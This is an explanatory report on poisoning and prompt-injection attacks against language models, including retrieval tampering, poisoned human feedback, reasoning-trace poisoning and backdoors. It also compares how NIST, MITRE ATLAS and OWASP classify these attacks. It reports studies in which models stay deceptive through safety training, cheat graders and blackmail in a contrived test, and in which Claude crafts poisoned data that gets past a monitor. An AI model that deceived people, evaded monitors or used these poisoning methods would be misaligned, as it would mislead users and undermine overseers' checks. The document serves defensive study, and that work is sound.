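Real cases of tampering with retrieved text are easiest to find in AI search, where the store is the web. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI summary that falsely reported the deaths of Donald Trump and JD Vance from rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) traces the story to a Reddit group that invents falsehoods for AI systems to repeat. According to AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo*, the summary cited a false article from the site WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool, and fixed the result.

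OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text in a public list of AI incidents, calls the case data poisoning and attributes the answer partly to poisoned training data. The evidence suggests instead that the AI looked the story up when it answered. The story dated the invented death to June 7, less than three weeks before the first reports of the error. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) dates the Reddit group to January. DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on other companies' models, and several of those that Dellinger lists, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, came out in 2025, before the group started. DuckDuckGo's summary also named the web page that contained the story, and the company corrected the answer quickly, although it doesn't train these models.

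A single publisher can introduce the falsehood without an organised campaign. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter who planted the hot-dog ranking describes how AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study published by a company. If only one page addresses a question, the AI's answer has a good chance of coming from that page.

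### Learned or looked up?

The distinction between training time and test time is central to a dispute over the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Chatbots have sometimes repeated those claims. One explanation is that the models learned them in training. The other is that the chatbots searched the web for an obscure claim and found little except the network's pages, a situation that researchers call a data void.

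DFRLab's count of Pravda items in Common Crawl shows that the training route is possible, but not how many items got through developers' filters or what effect they had. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents doesn't settle this either, because it was for a backdoor with a rare trigger, whereas a false claim about a well-known event in the war in Ukraine competes with a lot of genuine reporting in the same corpus.

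PoisonedRAG shows how little text an attacker needs to influence an answer based on lookup. If a search returns five passages and the network wrote all five, the model has no other source in the prompt to compare them with. But a data void, where nobody else discusses a claim, doesn't by itself prove that a chatbot looked the claim up, because the training data would also contain little competing text.

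A test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, offers some indirect evidence. It put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and did so better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June 2026, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. The shelling was probably too recent for the models' training data, so the chatbots probably relied on search, and an attack on a famous monastery gets plenty of reliable coverage, unlike a topic in a data void. The result fits the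 lookup explanation, but the test covered propaganda in general and didn't compare the same model with and without search.

Such a comparison would be the most direct way to separate the two routes. If a model repeats a claim with search turned off, and the prompt doesn't suggest the claim, the model has learned it. If the claim appears only with search on, and disappears when the operator removes the suspect pages from the results, it came from lookup. In the notation for retrieval, with $P$ for the suspect pages, this means comparing

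$$M_\theta(q), \quad M_\theta(q, R_k(q, D)) \quad \text{and} \quad M_\theta(q, R_k(q, D \setminus P))$$

If both routes contribute to the same answer, removing the pages makes the claim less frequent but does not eliminate it. Outsiders can run the first two tests on any model available with and without search, but the third usually requires the operator's help.

Dates and citations are weaker evidence, but anyone can check them. A citation shows that the system retrieved a page, though the model may also have learned the claim in training. The rabies story avoids this problem because it was newer than the models. Many Pravda claims are years old and could have reached a model through training or search. Lookup is clearly the better explanation for recent claims, but the question will stay unsettled for older ones until someone publishes the comparison with search turned off.

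The answer affects who can fix the problem. A search operator can drop a network of sites from its results within a day, but if a model has learned the sites' claims, its developer has to train it further or correct its answers some other way. A falsehood can also move from search results into training data. Many articles about DuckDuckGo's mistake repeat the rabies story, and crawlers may collect them to train the next models.

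## What happens when a deployed model is trained again on data from its users?

Huang and colleagues mention in a footnote to their 2011 paper that webmail users might mislabel messages on purpose. An outsider who sends mail usually can't control how the recipient labels it, but anyone can open a webmail account and label messages. If the provider trains a shared filter on its users' labels, dishonest users can affect which messages everyone else receives.

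Chatbots can have a similar loop. A user types a prompt, the current version of the model writes an answer, and the user may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The company keeps some of these records and later fine-tunes a model on them. Let $\theta_v$ stand for the parameters of version $v$, $U_v$ for the records of its use, $F$ for the company's filtering and $D$ for any other training data. The next version is then

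$$\theta_{v+1} = H(\theta_v, F(U_v) \cup D)$$

When a deployed model is trained again on data from its users, a prompt that was a test input for one version becomes part of a training example for the next. An online learner also trains on its test inputs, but here weeks or months may pass between the prompt and the training.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose that they may train on users' chats, depending mostly on the users' settings or consent. Asking for consent protects users' privacy but doesn't keep attackers out, because an attacker will agree. Under the Berkeley definition, a hostile prompt may be causative if the user has opted in to training, but the same prompt can only be exploratory if the user has opted out.

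An agent's records also contain the web pages, emails and files that it opened. If a company trains on those records, the people who wrote that material could influence the next model without using the product.

Feedback can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking. In April 2025, OpenAI published an explanation of why GPT-4o had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) cites this case as evidence that companies periodically retrain on users' feedback and that this is risky.

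### A dishonest annotator

Companies also pay annotators to choose the better of two answers to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company trains a second network, called the reward model, to predict these choices. It then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who writes harmful requests that end in a secret trigger word and always chooses the more harmful answer. If $R(p, a)$ is the reward model's score for answer $a$ to prompt $p$, and $t$ is the trigger, the attacker wants

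$$R(p, \text{safe}) > R(p, \text{harmful}) \quad \text{but} \quad R(p + t, \text{safe}) < R(p + t, \text{harmful})$$

A chatbot trained on these scores should refuse harmful requests as usual, but comply with any of them when the trigger is present.

The researchers simulated this annotator by altering a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) was enough to corrupt the reward model. On prompts with the trigger, it scored the safe answer higher in 44% of pairs, down from 75% and worse than guessing. On prompts without the trigger, its accuracy held up even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem.

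Corrupting the chatbot took about ten times as much poisoned data. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, for the backdoor to survive both stages of training. In the second stage, the chatbot writes the answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker no longer controls either. Less was enough when the models trained for longer or when the attacker targeted a single subject, such as murder.

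The attack also assumes that the company reuses the annotators' prompts in the second stage. Rando and Tramèr point out that a company could have one person write each prompt and another rank the answers. The attacker could then write an example but not label it.

### A coin flip and a thumbs-up

A chatbot user has less control than this annotator. The user chooses the prompt and the rating, but can reward only an answer that the model gives. Hillel and colleagues worked around this limit by asking the model to flip a coin. In one test, heads meant replying that a "wag" is an African jungle animal, and tails meant replying that no such species exists. The attacker gave a thumbs-up to the false answer and a thumbs-down to the true one.

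The coin flip keeps the false answer common enough to reward without making it certain. If the model never gives the answer, there is nothing to reward, and if it always does, a reward has little left to change. The effect is easy to calculate for a model that chooses between two answers. If it gives the false one with probability $p$, a small increase in that answer's log-odds raises $p$ at a rate of

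$$p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is one half, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. In practice, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time when told to flip a coin, and the two 7-billion-parameter models in the study did so 47% and 68% of the time.

The researchers then trained one of the smaller models, Zephyr, on 2,000 ratings, 10% from the attacker and 90% from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. Afterwards, they asked the model about wags without mentioning a coin. When the question offered a true and a false statement, the model chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. The rate was 65% if the attacker had also added "What is a Wag?" to the end of each coin-flip prompt. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

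The number of poisoned ratings again mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's ratings all push the model in the same direction, while honest ratings are mostly about other things and don't push it back.

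But other users seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When the researchers asked open questions about wags or the stock market, the model went back to its original answers, even after training on 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. An attacker is unlikely to supply half the ratings for a popular service.

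The attack worked much better on code. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were poisoned, the model left out an important security check in 60% of the programs it wrote for open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it knows. If so, the main danger to other users is that the model will choose a worse option from those it already knows, and they may not notice.

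The training method also made a large difference. These results come from a method that uses separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With a method that compares pairs of answers, the researchers report effects of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. These are far smaller than the main results, though the researchers call them comparable. They also couldn't test the private safeguards of commercial services, which might detect an account that keeps rating coin flips.

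### Right answers with altered reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use these reasoning traces to train other models. Discarding traces that end in a wrong answer doesn't stop Thought-Transfer, an attack by Chaudhari and colleagues that leaves every question and final answer unchanged.

Their attacker alters a few traces in a dataset and uploads it to a public site. Another language model weaves the unwanted material into the reasoning. For example, a trace that solves a chemistry problem might credit an invented textbook for the method. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,000 traces, 10 of them altered. In the programming test, they altered 200 out of 20,000. They then asked questions of a kind that didn't appear in the training data:

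| Planted behaviour | Subject of the altered traces | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending an invented chemistry textbook | Organic chemistry | 79% |
| A false belief about a chemical concept | Organic chemistry | 43% |
| Recommending a particular VPN (a privacy service) | Organic chemistry | 69% |
| Exaggerating the anonymity that VPNs provide | Organic chemistry | 22% |
| Using the wrong software library to collect web data | Various programming tasks | 98% |

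Chemistry problems changed the model's advice about online privacy. False beliefs were harder to plant than recommendations, probably because they conflicted with correct information from pretraining. Questions on other subjects never triggered the textbook recommendation.

The trained model also did better on standard tests. For example, its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 78.0% to 88.2%. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that this gives people a reason to adopt the poisoned dataset. The gains are measured against the model before any training on reasoning, so most of the improvement comes from the clean traces. Still, a developer who looked only at test scores would consider the dataset useful.

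This attack uses a public dataset, not a company's own records. The study did not test whether a user could do the same through a chatbot. The user would have to get the model to write suitable traces, and the attack would then depend on the company selecting them for training.

Other fine-tuning attacks need neither a trigger nor altered reasoning. Sun and colleagues planted particular names, places or years in stories and poems, so that simply asking for a poem could make the model include them. With about 1% of the examples poisoned, and in each model's most vulnerable setting, the success rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models tested. The average across all models and settings was 38.8%. The attack was much less effective when the models were trained to predict the request as well as the response.

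### Can clean data remove the poison?

Retraining a deployed model on honest data can gradually remove behaviour that an attacker planted earlier. This sometimes happens when the new examples directly contradict that behaviour, as in Souly and colleagues' test on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Fine-tuning on clean data about other subjects may do little to remove a planted behaviour. Chaudhari and colleagues took a model that had learned such a behaviour and fine-tuned it on a clean reasoning dataset the same size as the poisoned one, and the attack's success rate went from 81% to 80%. In a smaller model, training on 10,000 pairs of good and bad mathematical reasoning lowered the rate from 60% to 51%, but the model's score on mathematics problems also fell, from 63.8% to 51.2%. Neither dataset was likely to teach the model which products not to recommend.

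Safety training can fail too. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), from Anthropic, describes models trained to be secretly malicious that stayed deceptive through later safety training. Training on harmless data can also hide a bad behaviour without removing it. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and others in which such training suppressed models' learned misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour came back when a prompt resembled the original training data. A company that tested only ordinary prompts would miss it.

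Clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data, as Clarke and colleagues found with archaic bird names. They found the same effect with data in which nobody could see the planted behaviour. This second experiment builds on *Subliminal Learning* (2025), in which Anthropic reported that a model can pass on its traits through text that appears unrelated to them. For instance, a model that preferred owls passed on this preference through lists of numbers. The transfer works only if both models share a base model, as successive versions of a chatbot may.

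Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists never answered in German, even after many more training steps. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction about German. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

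The full version of their regression model takes account of how many examples there are of each kind. The share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary prompts containing the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$.

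With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of about 3%. Adding 1,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 37%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. If the clean examples are about something else entirely, $q$ is 0 and $L$ stays at about 3% however many the developer adds.

Experiments with general instructions as the clean data mostly fit this. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the model gave no German answers. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks under a system prompt that told it only to satisfy the grading program. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of other questions under that prompt. The rate was 15.7% when honest answers to similar tasks made up four fifths of the data, 9.7% when general instructions replaced those answers,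 and 6.0% when mathematics problems did.

A company's records could easily provide the matching clean data. If an attacker's conversations all contain an unusual name or phrase, millions of other users will have asked for the same kinds of help without it. But Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned data in one training run, so their results don't show that training on clean data afterwards strengthens a backdoor. They fine-tuned only small models, and the larger of their two language models needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the German backdoor.

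Little research covers what happens over many rounds of retraining. In its review of work on emergent misalignment, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) says that how models respond to repeated cycles of bad and good training is largely unexplored.

### Data that passes inspection

The delay between collecting conversations and training on them helps only if the company can recognise bad data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write data intended to make a small research model misaligned, and let it try repeatedly to get the data past a monitor for harmful training data, similar to those Anthropic uses in production. After enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the monitor and still made the model misaligned.

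Claude could test data against a company's private monitor, which a chatbot user normally can't do. Anthropic also uses other defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. Still, the experiment shows that a monitor's approval doesn't prove data is safe to train on, and the researchers suggest using such examples to improve future monitors.

Altered reasoning traces are also hard to detect. Chaudhari and colleagues tried discarding traces with unusually high perplexity, but a threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned traces also discarded 18% of the clean ones. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each trace for consistency. At a threshold that discarded 14% of clean traces, this caught 41% of the poisoned traces in which the attacker had added the extra reasoning at the end, but only 18% of those in which a language model had blended it in.

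Screening data before retraining may not catch harmful text. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) examines text that teaches models false facts and can make them misaligned. Two screening models didn't flag any of these datasets as harmful, though one of them, Llama Guard, flagged 48.8% of a dataset of prudent financial advice, apparently because of its subject. A simple classifier learned to distinguish two versions of the false-fact text by their wording with 89.3% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 59.6% on a fact it hadn't trained on. So a company that had found one bad dataset might still miss another that taught a different false fact.

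Unwanted behaviour can also pass from one model to another without an attacker. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines a version of Google's Gemini trained to imitate another model's answers. It was sometimes confused about dates, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The paper traces both behaviours largely to the model that wrote the answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. A set of examples that can be rewritten to fix a problem therefore may not include every example that causes it.

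An attacker may also target the screen, since it is often a trained model too. Anthropic has studied how attackers can poison fine-tuning data to plant backdoors in the classifiers that protect its chatbots from misuse.

As a precaution, a company can remove whatever identifies the source of each record before mixing the records. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the training examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of their experiment. Names are an easy case, and companies have privacy reasons to remove them anyway. An attacker could instead use an odd phrase or an unusual layout as the trigger, and the company would have to notice the trigger before removing it. A company can also test new data by training a small model on the full mixture instead of on the suspicious records alone, although it would still have to guess which prompts might set off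 the behaviour.

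## Where do current official taxonomies draw the line?

A company that finds a hostile conversation in its records has to decide whether to log it as an attack on the deployed chatbot or on the next version's training data. Security teams usually take such labels from published taxonomies, the best known of which come from NIST, MITRE and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security. None is legally binding, but Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security testing, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's lists as a baseline.

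### NIST's two stages

NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy in March 2025. As of early December 2026, NIST's publication page showed a few corrections to that edition but no successor. The taxonomy treats predictive AI, such as spam filters and image classifiers, separately from generative AI.

For predictive AI, NIST assigns poisoning to the training stage, and evasion and privacy attacks to the deployment stage. Separately from the stages, it lists six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the test inputs or the source code, or may only be able to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels on planted examples. NIST thus covers both what an attacker can influence, which is the Berkeley distinction, and when the attack happens, which is a later one.

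NIST goes too far in calling backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. The red herring attack of 2006 also required both, since the worm's author had to change later copies of the worm to benefit from the early ones. It isn't a backdoor by NIST's definition, which requires the same pattern in the poisoned examples and the test inputs. An investigator who relied on NIST's claim might find poisoned samples with no trigger, stop checking later traffic, and miss the later worms.

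Some backdoors also don't require control of test data. With Hu and colleagues' file path trigger, for example, the victim supplies the trigger.

### A prompt with several authors

For generative AI, NIST keeps the two stages but lists only four capabilities. It drops control of test inputs because different people may write different parts of a prompt. An attacker who is the user has query access and can carry out what NIST calls a direct prompting attack. An attacker who can change a document or web page that the model will read while in use has "resource control" and can carry out what NIST calls indirect prompt injection.

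Under these definitions, a planted web page is data poisoning if a developer scrapes it for training, and indirect prompt injection if a chatbot reads it while answering. NIST also classes PoisonedRAG as indirect prompt injection, under the name "knowledge base poisoning". In that attack, five planted texts per question determined most answers. NIST's glossary describes retrieval as a way to change a model's "internal knowledge" without retraining, but "internal" is the wrong word because the model's parameters stay the same. Taken literally, the glossary's description would make tampering with the retrieval store very close to poisoning the model.

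Attacks that use fine-tuning fall into several categories. Planting examples in the fine-tuning data is data poisoning, and offering others a maliciously trained model is model poisoning. Using a public fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals is what NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention, a kind of misuse. A customer who does this attacks during training but needn't deceive anyone about the data, so checking the data for hidden triggers wouldn't help.

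NIST recognises that human feedback can bring poisoned data into training, but it lists query access and control of training data as separate capabilities. A chatbot user may have both, so if the company in the opening example trains on chats, it should log the conversation under both headings.

NIST mentions agent memory only in passing, as a feature that some agents have. It wrote in 2025 that security research on agents was still at an early stage.

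### Grouping attacks by what the attacker gains

MITRE ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's aim at a given step of an intrusion. MITRE publishes a new release about once a month. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, describes the release dated July 31, 2026. That release lists Training Data Poisoning, RAG Poisoning (tampering with a retrieval store) and AI Agent Context Poisoning under the tactic Persistence, because each gives the attacker lasting influence.

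ATLAS groups a document store and an agent's memory with a model's training data, and distinguishes training from use only in the names of its techniques. NIST instead groups the document store with the prompt.

MITRE added context poisoning to ATLAS in October 2025, with separate entries for memory and for threads (*Updates*, 2025). The attacker either gets a model to save instructions or preferences to its memory, or relies on the model rereading earlier messages in the same conversation (MITRE, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*). Thread poisoning may last only as long as the conversation, so it is persistent only in a loose sense.

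Each technique also has a maturity rating. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means that a real attacker has used it. Vectra AI reports that training data poisoning is rated "realized", while RAG poisoning and context poisoning are only "demonstrated". Training data poisoning also covers machine learning other than language models, so its rating doesn't mean that attackers have poisoned the pretraining of a commercial language model. For example, Vectra AI's list of incidents includes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late 2017 and early 2018.

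### How OWASP widened "poisoning"

Every edition of OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language model applications has included poisoning, but the entry's scope has widened. In 2023 it was called Training Data Poisoning. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding data. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on August 3, and Respan reports that its poisoning entry extends to any point where a system ingests, transforms, retrieves or reuses data. Under this definition, poisoning can happen after training ends.

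The wider entry overlaps with others on the list. Prompt Injection covers harmful input from retrieved pages, tool results and saved memories. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers attacks on similarity search, including in agent memory, many of which use text that contains no instructions. PoisonedRAG fits that entry as well as the poisoning one, because its texts included the user's question so that the search would find them.

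OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. The list for language models applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agent list applies once the model can use tools, carry memory between sessions and trigger further actions. Many incidents fall near that boundary, and Respan says OWASP advises reading both lists.

The agent list includes an entry called Memory & Context Poisoning. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06*, another vendor's guide, says the entry covers retrieval stores, vector databases and conversation history. The guide contrasts this with prompt injection, which "resets when the session ends". That contrast no longer works well, because the 2026 description of prompt injection includes injections that persist in memory.

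Another OWASP guide, *3. Development-time threats*, explains that training data is usually present only during development, with two exceptions: a model that keeps training on data collected in use, and text retrieved from a repository and added to a prompt. The first exception is plainly right, but the second is right only if the learner is the whole question-answering system.

### Four cases

The schemes name some of the following cases directly. Where they don't, the table gives the entry whose definition fits best, marked "closest".

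| Case | NIST (March 2025) | MITRE ATLAS (July 2026) | OWASP list for language models (2026) | OWASP list for agents (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted page that a developer crawls for pretraining | Data poisoning, at training time | Training Data Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning | Left to the list for language models |
| The same page, fetched by search | Indirect prompt injection, at deployment | Closest: RAG Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning, or Prompt Injection if the page gives instructions | Agent Goal Hijack if it redirects the agent |
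| A bad demonstration in a prompt | Closest: direct prompting if the user wrote it, indirect prompt injection if an outsider did | Closest: context poisoning through the thread, or RAG Poisoning if software retrieved it | Closest: Prompt Injection, or Data and Model Poisoning if software retrieved it | Closest: Memory & Context Poisoning |
| A false note in an agent's memory | Closest: indirect prompt injection | AI Agent Context Poisoning, through memory | Closest: Prompt Injection | Memory & Context Poisoning |

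NIST, ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models agree on how to classify the page only when it is in the pretraining data. When a chatbot fetches the same page by search, NIST classifies it as an attack on the input, while ATLAS and OWASP have entries that classify it as poisoning. The OECD's label of "data poisoning" for the rabies story therefore fits OWASP's 2026 wording, even though the story probably didn't come from training data.

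These overlaps also affect statistics. For the 2026 list, OWASP's project sorted 6,639 incidents into categories. The incident counts received a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and a community vote received the rest. By incident count alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. According to Respan, the project's leaders think this is because companies defend against it so heavily that few successful attacks become public. Sorting may also have contributed, since an incident in which a chatbot repeats a planted page could count as prompt injection, poisoning or misinformation.

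Converting one scheme's labels into another's doesn't always help. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to 25 other frameworks, including ATLAS. But Vectra AI found that the appendix to OWASP's 2026 list links poisoning to ATLAS only by tactic. Poisoned training data, poisoned document stores and poisoned memories all fall under the Persistence tactic, so readers can't tell from that link which of them to look for.

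### What a defender would do differently

If the planted page is in the pretraining data, the label makes little difference, because only the model's developer can clean that data. ATLAS suggests the developer sanitise the data, record where it came from and control access to it. A company that only uses the model can test it and, as NIST advises, design the application on the assumption that the model's output may be malicious.

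The choice of scheme matters much more for a page fetched by search. NIST's suggested defences against indirect prompt injection include removing instructions from outside text, training models to give such text less authority, and splitting work between models with different permissions. The first two can stop a page containing an instruction to forward an email, but they do little about a page that contains false information and no instructions, such as the most successful texts in PoisonedRAG.

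A team that followed OWASP's wider definition would treat the document store more like a training set and ask who can add to it. This is the better approach for a company's own documents, but it is less useful for search over the open web, where anyone can publish and the operator can only choose which sites to trust.

In the July release of ATLAS, Vectra AI found only two mitigations linked to RAG poisoning: guardrails on the model and adversarial testing. Access control and records of where data came from are linked to training data poisoning but not to RAG poisoning, although both would help protect a retrieval store. A team that worked only from those links could leave the store open to anyone with an account.

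Treating an attack as ordinary prompt injection could do the most harm in the case of the false note in memory. A team that expects the effect to end with the session might close the conversation, block the sender and leave the note in place. ATLAS recommends "memory hardening" for this case, which at least points the team to the stored records. The team would also have to search for any copies the agent has made.

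The ATLAS label can mislead defenders about where to start, too. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, researchers disclosed an attack that places text in log fields, which an AI agent later reads and acts on. It succeeded 90% of the time against one coding agent. Vectra AI classes it as context poisoning, for which ATLAS suggests memory hardening and adversarial testing. But if the agent rereads the log each time, there may be nothing in its memory to harden. NIST's term, indirect prompt injection, would lead defenders to the log and the agent's permissions, which are better places to start.

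No scheme has an entry specifically for bad demonstrations, the worked examples in a prompt, and the hardest case to classify is a prompt that a company buys from a dishonest freelance writer. NIST defines prompt injection as exploiting the way an application joins untrusted input to a prompt written by someone more trusted. Here the attack is in the trusted prompt itself, so filters on user messages and retrieved pages would never examine it. The company would have to review the worked examples before installing them, as it would review code from an outside supplier, and again whenever the supplier sends a new version.
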